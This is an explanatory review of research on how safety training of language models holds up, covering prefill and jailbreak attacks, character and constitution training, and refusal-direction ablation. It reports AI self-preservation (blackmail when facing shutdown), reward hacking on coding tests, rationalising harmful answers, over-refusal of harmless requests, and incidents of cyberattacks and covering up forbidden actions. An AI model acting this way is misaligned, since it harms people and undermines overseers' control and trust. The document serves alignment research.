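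Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals without erasing its knowledge of what is harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. In models whose refusals had weakened, a simple classifier could still detect harmfulness from the internal activations. The paper also cites earlier work that links weakened refusals more to instruction-style data than to task-style data.

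Developers can reduce the damage by including safety reasoning in the later training. Yong and Bach added 50 random STAR-1 examples to 1,000 science and mathematics examples, and the resulting 7B model refused more than 95% of harmful requests without losing reasoning ability. About 37% of its safe responses still contained excuses for complying, but the model refused anyway. Adding safety examples only helps when whoever fine-tunes the model wants to keep it safe.

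### When can a model recover from a bad start?

The main argument for reasoning is that it gives the model a chance to notice a mistake before it answers. Li and colleagues found some support for this. With the strongly worded prefixes, the attack success rate was 5.8 points lower on average with reasoning than without it. For GPT-OSS-120B on AdvBench, it was 0% with reasoning and 35.2% without.

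Safety training usually gives a model little practice at recovering from flawed reasoning, just as it gives little practice at recovering from prefilled answers. Peng and colleagues therefore changed RL so that, for half of the safety prompts, the model had to continue from flawed reasoning written by another model. This reasoning was unsafe for harmful prompts and overcautious for harmless ones, so the model had to change course to earn a high reward.

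They compared this recovery training with SFT and ordinary RL on the same dataset. The table shows results for the DeepSeek-derived Llama-8B model, with the share of safe answers in the first three columns.

| Training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, reasoning prefilled | WildJailbreak | Helpfulness, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 57.8% | 45.1% | 24.4% | 90.4% |
| SFT | 73.5% | 57.5% | 71.6% | 80.0% |
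| RL | 96.8% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 78.0% |
| RL with recovery training | 99.7% | 98.7% | 88.8% | 91.9% |

The model trained with ordinary RL was safer than the SFT model under prefilling, but only because it was safer to begin with. Prefilling lowered the RL model's safety by 18 points and the SFT model's by 16. RL alone therefore didn't make the model better at recovering from a bad start, though practice with bad starts did.

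When the researchers replaced all of the reasoning and left the model to write only the answer, the model with recovery training still gave safe answers 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after ordinary RL. It gave safe answers 97.4% of the time after three rounds in which the researchers told it to start again and reinserted the flawed reasoning. But the inserted reasoning came from a small model and wasn't optimised against the one being tested. With unfamiliar jailbreaks in the prompt, the share of safe answers ranged from 79% to 88%.

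The method also depended on the starts being bad and not too common. Starting the model with safe reasoning worked less well than ordinary RL, because the model could earn the reward just by continuing. When every harmful prompt came with a bad start, the model became less safe than when only some did, because it never practised starting safely by itself.

SFT can also teach a model to recover when its reasoning goes wrong. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, edited 1,000 reasoning examples to include a drift towards compliance or needless refusal, followed by a correction. On 150 pieces of reasoning altered to turn towards compliance, a DeepSeek-derived 7B model had an ASR of 9.3% after this training, 54.7% after STAR-1 and 74.7% with no added safety training.

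RealSafe-R1, a version of the same model trained on 15,000 safety examples, had an ASR of 14.7% on this test. It also refused 66.4% of harmless XSTest questions, compared with 18.0% for the AdvChain model, so some of its resistance probably came from refusing too readily.

Zhu and colleagues argue that models need such examples because small errors in reasoning otherwise grow step by step. They found that harm rose during the reasoning, but they had selected responses that began safely and ended harmfully. Some rise was therefore inevitable, which makes the hijacking test better evidence for their argument.

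Intervening from outside the model can also restore safety if it happens early in the reasoning. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) used a separate model to monitor the reasoning of models that handle images and text, and inserted a short safety reminder when it detected a problem. This cut one model's ASR from 63.3% to 5.7%, and intervening within the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough.

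Models recover much less often when the reasoning goes wrong subtly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-ReSET* with H-CoT, a set of hijacked reasoning traces that gradually make a harmful request seem less serious. After Peng and colleagues' recovery training, two DeepSeek-derived models gave safe answers only 2.0% and 10.5% of the time. After ordinary RL, the rates were 3.0% and 1.0%.

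Zhang and colleagues instead trained each model to recover from its own mistakes. During RL, a monitoring model found the point where the reasoning first became unsafe, and later training restarted from there. This raised the share of safe answers on H-CoT, which uses subtly hijacked reasoning, to 23.5% and 37%, so the models still failed most of the time. Training on the model's own mistakes may have helped, but the method also spent more of its training on prompts that the model had got wrong, which may explain part of the improvement.

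## Does teaching principles work better than showing examples?

Training a model on the reasons for good behaviour usually works better than training it only on examples of that behaviour. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. However, the most effective training also used very carefully written examples, so the principles may not explain all of the improvement.

### A tempting chance to misbehave

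Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried to fix agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something plainly unethical to protect itself or its goal. Their paper, *Teaching Claude Why*, describes a well-known test in which a model reads a company's email and learns that the person about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to a shorter Anthropic account also titled *Teaching Claude why*. The researchers call such invented scenarios honeypots. Their main measure averaged results from three of them, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

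Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat without tools. The researchers concluded that because of this gap, the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, including from science fiction, when it faced unfamiliar agentic situations. In one sabotage scenario, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

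They also considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They think it had not, because misalignment fell during further RL. But that RL used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the fall is weak evidence about whether training for other abilities had contributed.

### Right actions and right reasons

To train on scenarios like those in the test, the researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of them, sampled responses, and kept about 10,000 in which the model refused the unethical option. SFT on these responses lowered Sonnet 4's misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training worked less well. The researchers think the preference model evaluated such situations poorly. If so, RL with the same preference model might not have helped either.

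They then sampled new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, the developer's text that comes before a conversation. In the best version, they instructed the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instructions before training, as in deliberative alignment. The model made the same kind of choice as before but put more effort into explaining the ethics. These explanations were part of the visible response because the separate reasoning mode was off. Training on these responses cut the misalignment rate to about 3%.

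| SFT data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | | 19% |

### Advice instead of rehearsal

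The advice data is stronger evidence because it is so different from the test. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, and asks the model what to do. In one, a security specialist for a power grid wants automated defences to act more often without human approval. The model discusses the trade-offs and suggests faster approval procedures, but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. The model has no tools, and its own survival is not at stake.

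Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The advice-trained model also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on test-like scenarios can therefore make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

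The choice of topic wasn't enough. To build the dataset, Claude wrote and revised the users' questions, then answered them under instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, it reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part better. Leaving the questions unrevised raised the misalignment rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error, but skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

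This complicates the case for principles over examples. The unrevised answers came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, yet training on them had very little effect. The successful data also consisted of examples, but much better ones. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote them, so their quality didn't depend on a stronger teacher. Kutasov and colleagues also report that RL on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects to SFT.

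### Learning the constitution from documents

A developer can also teach principles without showing the model any conversations. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), the model trains on generated texts that resemble pretraining documents. Anthropic's texts included blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. In the stories, a narrator could explain why a character acts as it does. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none specifically targeted blackmail.

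SDF on a large set of constitutional documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling as the set grew to 350 million tokens. These results can't be compared directly with those from the advice data, because the SDF experiments began with a base model given only a little general chat training, while the advice experiments began with the finished Claude Sonnet 4.

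Kutasov and colleagues also rewrote the documents as questions and answers and trained other models on those. The models trained on the documents themselves recalled the constitution better and made up less about it. The researchers suggest that this is because models are used to learning facts from documents during pretraining, while answering questions about unfamiliar facts may teach them to invent things.

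Models that recalled a constitution better also tended to answer open-ended questions better and to blackmail less, which suggests that they weren't only learning to recite it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap, so a model can learn about a character without fully adopting it.

### Does the effect survive reinforcement learning?

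To find out whether these gains last, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model:

- one with SFT on general chat and agentic data;
- one with constitutional SDF, then the same SFT;
- one with constitutional SDF, then high-quality SFT on harmlessness;
- one with constitutional SDF, then high-quality SFT on questions about the model's values and beliefs.

All four versions then went through the same RL, which rewarded harmlessness. Anthropic reports that those that began better aligned stayed ahead throughout, both in avoiding bad behaviour and in acting admirably, so the earlier training still made a difference after RL.

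The first two versions differ only in the documents, so comparing them isolates the effect of SDF. No version had high-quality SFT without the documents, so we can't tell whether good examples alone would have done as well. The RL pushed in the same direction as the earlier training, which makes it a gentler test than fine-tuning on an unrelated task or RL that rewards success by any means. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

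OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less favourable result. It trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well, and another on documents about AIs choosing badly. A third copy skipped this step. All three then had SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

The first copy did best on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, and the second did worst. On more realistic chat tests, those two didn't differ consistently. Both did at least as well as the third copy, so the benefit may have come from reading about AI alignment at all. On agentic tests, the three copies' averages didn't differ significantly.

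The two companies' results don't directly conflict. OpenAI's documents described fictional choices and didn't teach the model its own constitution, and OpenAI's later training didn't reinforce good behaviour. In OpenAI's blackmail test, the copy trained on good behaviour still did better than the one trained on bad behaviour. But anyone relying on SDF should want to know whether its effects survive RL meant to improve the model's abilities, and Anthropic's harmlessness RL doesn't show this.

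### Tools that nobody needs

RL also generalised better when its tasks were more varied. Anthropic's usual harmlessness tasks covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or a jailbreak with little or no system prompt. The researchers kept the users' messages and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts were meant to describe circumstances in which helping would be acceptable. The tools were not useful for the request, and every conversation included a human.

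Mixing these tasks with the simple ones made scores on the honeypot tests improve faster, an effect Kutasov and colleagues describe as small but significant. This may mean that the model's good behaviour had depended partly on the conversation looking like an ordinary chat, which would fit the failures of Claude 4. But the tools and the system prompts changed together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the tools alone.

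### Two lessons from the same examples

Examples can be consistent with more than one principle. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with two copies of the base model Llama-3.1-8B, training each on documents about a different model spec. One spec explained a set of cheese preferences by a love of affordable things, and the other explained the same preferences by a love of American things. Both copies then had SFT on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

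The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Training on the documents without the cheese conversations produced weaker versions of both effects.

A simplified calculation shows why the documents matter. Suppose the model weighs two explanations, affordability ($A$) and America ($U$), for the examples $D$. By Bayes' rule,

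$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(U\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid U)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(U)}$$

If both explanations predict the cheese preferences equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and no number of such examples can favour one explanation over the other. The documents change the second ratio. Neural networks don't literally apply this rule, but it suggests that documents should matter less when the examples are varied enough to favour one explanation on their own.

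Li and colleagues then applied the method, MSM, to agentic misalignment. Their spec explained, among other things, why fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The SFT examples were short conversations, but the test used long tasks with tools, in which the model encountered information that it might be replaced.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: misalignment rate | Qwen3-32B: misalignment rate |
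|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| SFT with reasoning (deliberative baseline) | 48% | 14% |
| MSM, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

The baseline copies only the SFT stage of deliberative alignment, so the result doesn't show that MSM beats OpenAI's full method, which adds RL. The spec also dealt directly with self-preservation, the subject of the test, so the model had to apply the principles in a new setting but not to a new kind of wrongdoing.

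The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. The researchers varied the number of SFT examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. On Qwen3-32B, MSM matched the deliberative baseline with about a tenth of the examples, not counting the documents. With the most data, both approached zero misalignment. On this test, enough examples with reasoning made up for the missing documents, though a harder test might still show a difference.

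### Rules, reasons and worked cases

Li and colleagues also tested what a spec should contain by writing three versions with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one added many detailed subrules to match the length of the version with explanations. They used the same amount of training data for all three.

Both longer specs produced better behaviour than the bare rules. Explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing one failure, in which the model twisted a safety rule to justify harm. For Qwen2.5, this happened 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

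In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that detailed safety codes worked less well than a brief code accompanied by worked cases. They used each approach to generate safety reasoning for 500 harmful requests and trained two 8-billion-parameter models on the results. They also trained versions on a stock refusal.

The paper's method, CADA (case-augmented deliberative alignment), replaced supervised fine-tuning with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm. A refusal with reasoning scored 1, a refusal without it scored 0, and compliance scored −1. The table shows attack success rates on StrongREJECT under two attacks, PAIR and PAP, the second of which disguises requests with persuasion.

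| Training | Llama-3-8B: PAIR | Llama-3-8B: PAP | Deepthought-8B: PAIR | Deepthought-8B: PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| SFT, stock refusal | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| SFT, detailed codes | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| SFT, cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |
| DPO, cases | 37.8% | 13.7% | 81.1% | 35.1% |
| CADA | 20.4% | 8.1% | 76.2% | 23.0% |

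Cases did better than detailed codes in every column, though only slightly for Deepthought under PAIR. Stock refusals did better than SFT on cases in three of the four columns, and for Deepthought they beat CADA by a wide margin. The argument for cases therefore depends on how often the models refuse harmless requests. Jin and colleagues found that training on stock refusals made the models refuse many more of them, while the CADA models answered slightly more XSTest questions than before training (up from 88.0% to 89.1% for Llama).

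That last result is surprising because CADA trained only on harmful requests. A model could have earned the highest reward by refusing everything and giving a reason, the shortcut that spoiled the early TARS runs. CADA's model may not have learned this shortcut because training was short, with a single pass through 500 prompts in about eight batches, and penalised divergence from the starting model.

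The results of the two studies of rules conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues added subrules to a short spec, whereas Jin and colleagues compared a long code with a short one that came with cases, so the gain from the short code could come from the cases or from having fewer rules. The tests also measure different mistakes. Applying rules too rigidly doesn't lower a model's score on a blackmail test, but it does on harmless questions that look harmful. Neither study compares explanations directly with worked cases. Anthropic's advice data combines them, since each answer applies a principle to a particular situation and explains why.

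### How far do the principles reach?

These experiments all test distribution shift, either from chat to agentic work or from plain requests to disguised ones, and none tests prefilling. Only the RL runs at Anthropic and OpenAI test further training, and neither company then fine-tuned the models on harmful examples or on a customer's ordinary data.

Others at Anthropic are less optimistic, even about distribution shift. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey introduces the team's research plans by citing recent misconduct by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

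These incidents came after Anthropic adopted the new training, which Kutasov and colleagues had applied to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the agentic misalignment test, but a perfect score there evidently doesn't rule out serious misconduct elsewhere. Still, we can't conclude from the incidents that the training failed to help, because nobody knows how the same models would have behaved without it. Lindsey's judgement is about alignment training in general, and Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt, with its fall from 22% to 15%, illustrates it well.

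The wording of a principle may be a poor guide to what a model learns from it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, used SFT or DPO to train four base models on single values from Anthropic's constitution. They then measured how each model's behaviour changed when other values were at stake. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activations when it applied the values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45, but still left much unexplained. Developers therefore can't assume that training a model on one principle will also strengthen a similarly worded one.

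## Do trained-in values survive pressure and opposing training?

Developers also use written principles for character training, which aims to give a model a consistent set of traits and values. In chat, the trained character holds up fairly well against prompts that tell the model to drop it. Later training on something unrelated erodes some values and leaves others in place. When RL rewards breaking a rule, character-trained models learn to break it nearly as often as other models.

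### Open Character Training

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open version of character training, which companies such as Anthropic had previously described only in outline. They trained chat versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma (4 to 8 billion parameters) to take on eleven characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a secretly malicious one. Each character had a constitution of about ten first-person statements.

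The first stage was DPO. The preferred answers came from a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which was given the constitution along with the prompts. The rejected answers came from the model being trained, without the constitution. The loss also included a small SFT term and a KL penalty.

In the second stage, the DPO-trained model wrote about itself. It produced 10,000 reflections, such as encyclopedia-style biographies, and 2,000 conversations in which it played both sides. SFT on these texts was meant to teach details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

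To test whether the characters were more than role-play, the researchers told the models, in eight different ways, to stop acting and answer as themselves. A classifier predicted from each answer which of the eleven characters the model had. Characters that came only from a system prompt often disappeared. Activation steering held up well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Character training did best on average, and adding its second stage worked better than DPO alone.

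In a harder test, the original model answered a question in its ordinary manner, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, which combines how often its predictions are correct with the share of each character's answers it identifies. A perfect score is 1.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
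| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on self-written texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Maiya and colleagues call this a prefill attack, but it is milder than prefilling a harmful answer because the inserted turn was harmless. The classifier measured the model's manner, so a sarcastic refusal and sarcastic instructions for a burglary could both count as staying in character. The training recipe also works for the malicious character, so a character that is hard to dislodge isn't necessarily safe.

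Training can also change values that nobody meant to change. *Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) compared models trained on different constitutions and found that most took on the intended values, but with side effects on other values.

### Does the character carry over to agent tasks?

Other researchers gave ten of the published characters tool-use tasks that ended with the model sending an email, then ran the same classifier on the emails. The classifier's F1 was 0.86 to 0.94 in chat but only 0.29 to 0.55 in the emails, where guessing would score about 0.09. The second training stage still helped, since models with only the DPO stage scored 0.18 to 0.26.

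The drop may be due more to the email format than to the agentic setting. A model may tone down its character in any email, particularly one it writes on someone else's behalf. Having the models write emails in an ordinary chat would help separate the two explanations. The classifier may also recognise a character less well in business prose, because it was trained on chat answers.

The result resembles the failure of Claude 4's chat-based safety training in agentic scenarios, but it is much weaker evidence of a safety problem, because a model that leaves jokes out of a work email may still have its trained-in values.

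### Rewarding moral reasoning

Prompts can also give a model a new character that rejects its values. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, tested whether RL could make models resist this. The main experiment trained Gemma-2-27B with PPO on a repeated game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. The reward was

$$R = R_{\text{game}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

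where $R_{\text{game}}$ is the payoff from the game and $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ is a score from 0 to 4 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the model's moral reasoning. In a quarter of the games, the system prompt also told the model to play an amoral character.

The test consisted of 205 stories about dilemmas such as bribery and whistleblowing, each with four possible actions. Every action had a score from 0 (most ethical) to 1 (least ethical). Five kinds of attack in the system prompt pushed the model to ignore morality, for example by citing an invented expert or casting it as a ruthless fictional character.

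Two control models received random scores instead of the judge's. A random score $r$ doesn't depend on the answer $y$, so its average push on the weights is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=0$$

apart from any effect of PPO's clipping. If the control models had become more robust too, the cause would have been PPO itself or practice with the amoral characters.

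| Reward | Score without attack | Score in a named fictional role | Average rise over five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.060 | 0.280 | +0.175 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.045 | 0.167 | +0.030 |
| Moral actions in the game | 0.041 | 0.197 | +0.045 |
| Random, with amoral characters in training | 0.062 | 0.282 | +0.168 |
| Random, without them | 0.058 | 0.285 | +0.177 |

The random rewards made almost no difference. Practice with amoral characters wasn't necessary. In a smaller test with 30 stories, a model trained on the moral reasoning reward without it had an average rise of 0.031, compared with 0.162 before training and 0.153 after training on the game's payoff alone.

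These controls show that the judge's scores mattered, but not that their moral content did. Rewarding clear, careful reasoning on non-moral questions might also have made the model harder to manipulate, and Singh acknowledges that the study lacks this control. The reward for moral actions raises a similar doubt, because the model already cooperated almost all the time. Only 10 of 3,040 sampled responses earned that reward, yet the model became nearly as robust.

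Although the trained model was harder to talk out of ethical choices, named fictional characters still made it choose much less ethical actions. An unnamed fictional role had almost no effect. The model's accuracy on a 200-question benchmark about right and wrong also fell from 78% to about 67%, because its judgements changed. The study didn't train a model on the same moral material with SFT or DPO, so it can't show whether RL was needed.

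### Rewarding what the constitution forbids

Later training can oppose a model's values much more directly than a prompt can. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution and then rewarded it for breaking the constitution's rules. These rules told the model to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer six listed cheeses. The last two were useful for testing because the original model had neither preference.

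Character training began with SDF on 25 million tokens of documents about the constitution, then SFT on answers that gpt-oss-20b had written with the constitution in its context. It ended with 60 steps of GRPO, in which Claude judged whether each answer was helpful and followed the rules. The trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. They gave harmful answers to at most 1.4% of harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, compared with 8.1% for the original model.

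The first kind of opposing RL rewarded the model for answering harmful requests in this mathematical form and penalised it for answering plainly worded ones. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to 313 new requests in the mathematical form. In the last two rows, the constitution judge also scored all the other training prompts.

| Model | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
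|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained | up to 1.4% | 51–71% | 85–91% |
| gpt-oss-20b, constitution also rewarded | 8% | 67% | not run |
| Character-trained, constitution also rewarded | up to 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

Character training delayed the harmful behaviour but didn't prevent it. Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution delayed it further, though the rate of harmful behaviour was still rising at the end.

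The rule against harm can't explain the delay. A model whose constitution left out that rule reached 58.7% after 60 steps, within the range of the averages for models that had it (55.0% to 64.3%). The delay might come from the other rules or from the additional training.

The researchers applied the opposing RL to models trained only with SDF and SFT, and to models that had also been through RL on the constitution. Harmful answers became about equally common in both, so the earlier RL didn't make refusals noticeably harder to train away. This is a direct, though narrow, test of whether adding RL makes safety last longer.

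Another control replaced the harmful mathematical prompts with harmless ones and kept the rest of the training the same. Harmful answers rose only to about the original model's 8%, so most of the damage came from rewarding harm rather than from RL in general. The models also still refused plainly worded harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the damage.

The researchers tried reminding the models of their constitution, either by putting its text in the prompt or by prefilling the reasoning with a sentence about checking it. Both reminders usually lowered the rate of harmful answers, but most of the effect of the opposing RL remained.

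This result contrasts with the political stances that PPO barely moved, probably because a KL penalty held the model back.

### Keeping the rule and arguing around it

The character-trained models seemed to retain their rules. By the end of the opposing RL, 92% of their harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b. One model reasoned that a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon". Another dismissed the use of stolen credit cards as a "non-lethal crime".

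Character-trained models also reasoned about the rules more often. In about 86% of their seriously harmful answers, the reasoning called the request harmful or considered whether to answer it, compared with 24% for gpt-oss-20b. This gave them more opportunities to interpret a rule too narrowly to cover the request. But even among answers with such reasoning, they did so 72% of the time, compared with 25% for gpt-oss-20b.

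The reward judges never saw the reasoning, so nothing rewarded the excuses directly. Character training had taught the models to consult their rules, and the opposing RL rewarded answers that broke them. A model could consult its rules and still earn the reward by arguing that they didn't apply. Such excuses are at least visible in the reasoning, so a monitor could look for them during training.

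The reasons given for the rules made little difference. One version of the constitution gave no reasons, another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. Models trained on the three versions explained their preferences differently, but after the opposing RL they were about equally harmful and made similar excuses.

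In *Model Spec Midtraining*, by contrast, explaining the values behind safety rules made models twist those rules much less, but that study didn't reward models for breaking them. Loyalty to a country is also an unusual reason to avoid harm, and Khursheed and colleagues character-trained only one model on each version, so a better explanation might still help.

### Learning to cheat on coding tasks

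The second kind of opposing RL used coding tasks that the model could pass by cheating. The researchers then measured cheating on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, so no honest solution can pass. The cheating rate of gpt-oss-20b rose from 3% to 38%. The rate reached 52% for the model whose rules were simply assigned and 13% for the one whose rules came from loyalty to America. Repeated runs varied too much for the researchers to count the gap between these two models as a difference, so it doesn't show that giving reasons helped.

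After ordinary RL on bug fixing, with the tests protected from editing, the same two models had cheating rates of only 0.5% and 6.4%, so the cheating came mainly from rewards that could be gamed. Mixing questions about the constitution into the training didn't reduce the cheating, even though the answers made up about a quarter of the text the model generated. Those questions were single-turn conversations, and what the model learned from them evidently didn't carry over to coding with tools.

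The rule against gaming evaluations partly survived in other tasks. After the same RL, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b on a set of tasks that mostly involved writing, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases. After the RL on harmful requests, gpt-oss-20b lied more often under pressure, while the rate for the character-trained models barely rose.

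On another coding benchmark, Impossible-SWEbench, AI monitors caught fewer cheats by the character-trained models than by gpt-oss-20b. This was because the character-trained models had mostly cheated on different tasks, where cheating was harder to spot. On the 70 tasks where every model cheated, the monitors caught them about equally often, so the result doesn't show that the character-trained models had learned to hide their cheating.

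### What fades without opposition

Some values also weakened when later training did not reward the opposite values. After the ordinary RL on bug fixing, the two models' preference for American companies fell from nearly 100% to 59.5% and 77.0%. The cheese preference mostly survived, even after training on harmless prompts that greatly weakened the pro-American preference in some runs. The same later training can therefore weaken one rule from a constitution and leave another mostly intact.

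Studies that Khursheed and colleagues cite also found mixed results. The effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later RL for capabilities, but a small share of conflicting fine-tuning data erased the effects of training on documents about alignment. The effects of Anthropic's constitutional training also persisted through RL, but that RL rewarded harmlessness.

### Does character training stop misbehaviour from spreading?

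Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice, can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the examples teach the model what kind of character it is. If so, a firmly established character might limit the misbehavior to the topics of those examples.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the first part of this explanation. Models fine-tuned on answers from an evil character became broadly misaligned but kept general abilities, while those fine-tuned on incorrect advice lost ability and showed almost no misalignment. This shows that a trained character spreads easily across topics. However, the evil examples showed the character openly, so it is less clear that narrow training usually causes harm in the same way.

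Researchers have also tested whether the characters from *Open Character Training* protect models against harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous extreme sports advice, then asked them unrelated questions. The ordinary Qwen model gave severely misaligned answers 7.0% of the time, compared with 4.4% to 6.0% for the eleven character-trained versions.

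Even the mathematical and malicious characters reduced the rate, so good values can't fully explain the reduction. Any earlier fine-tuning might make a model harder to change, and the experiment had no control fine-tuned on neutral material. The judge may also have missed harm from the malicious character, which had learned to hide it behind helpful-looking advice. On Llama, most characters helped, but the sarcastic one lowered the average alignment score from 85.0 to 65.9 out of 100.

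The opposing-RL study can't settle whether character training limits wider misalignment, because severe misalignment on unrelated questions stayed at or below 0.5% in every model, including those without character training. However, Khursheed and colleagues report that in earlier work, character training reduced the wider misalignment caused by training a model never to refuse.

Low rates of misalignment on general questions can also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three other proposed remedies for emergent misalignment. All three reduced or eliminated it on the usual test questions, but it reappeared when the prompts resembled the harmful training data. A fair test of character training would therefore need both kinds of prompts. It would also need a comparison model with the same amount of neutral fine-tuning.

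## Do the methods build refusal differently inside the model?

Different training methods produce different refusal mechanisms inside a model, but researchers haven't shown that these differences determine how robust refusal is. The most direct comparison covers SFT, SFT with reasoning and ORPO, but not online RL.

### The refusal direction

As a model processes text, each token has an activation at every layer, a vector of up to several thousand numbers that the next layer reads and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction among these vectors that controls refusal. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the other:

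$$\mathbf{r}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}\mathbf{h}(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\mathbf{h}(x)$$

Here $H$ and $B$ are the harmful and harmless instructions, and $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is the activation at one layer and one token between the instruction and the answer. The researchers computed a vector for every layer and every such token, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on other prompts without much changing the model's other behaviour.

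Adding $\mathbf{r}$ to the activations at its layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. To remove the direction, the researchers used its unit-length version $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and replaced every activation with

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

after which the models answered harmful requests.

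Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then $\mathbf{r}$ is (4, 0). Adding $\mathbf{r}$ to a harmless prompt's activation of (1, 3) gives (5, 3). Removing the component along $\mathbf{r}$ from a harmful prompt's activation of (5, 3) gives (0, 3). The second number, which might carry the topic, stays the same in both cases.

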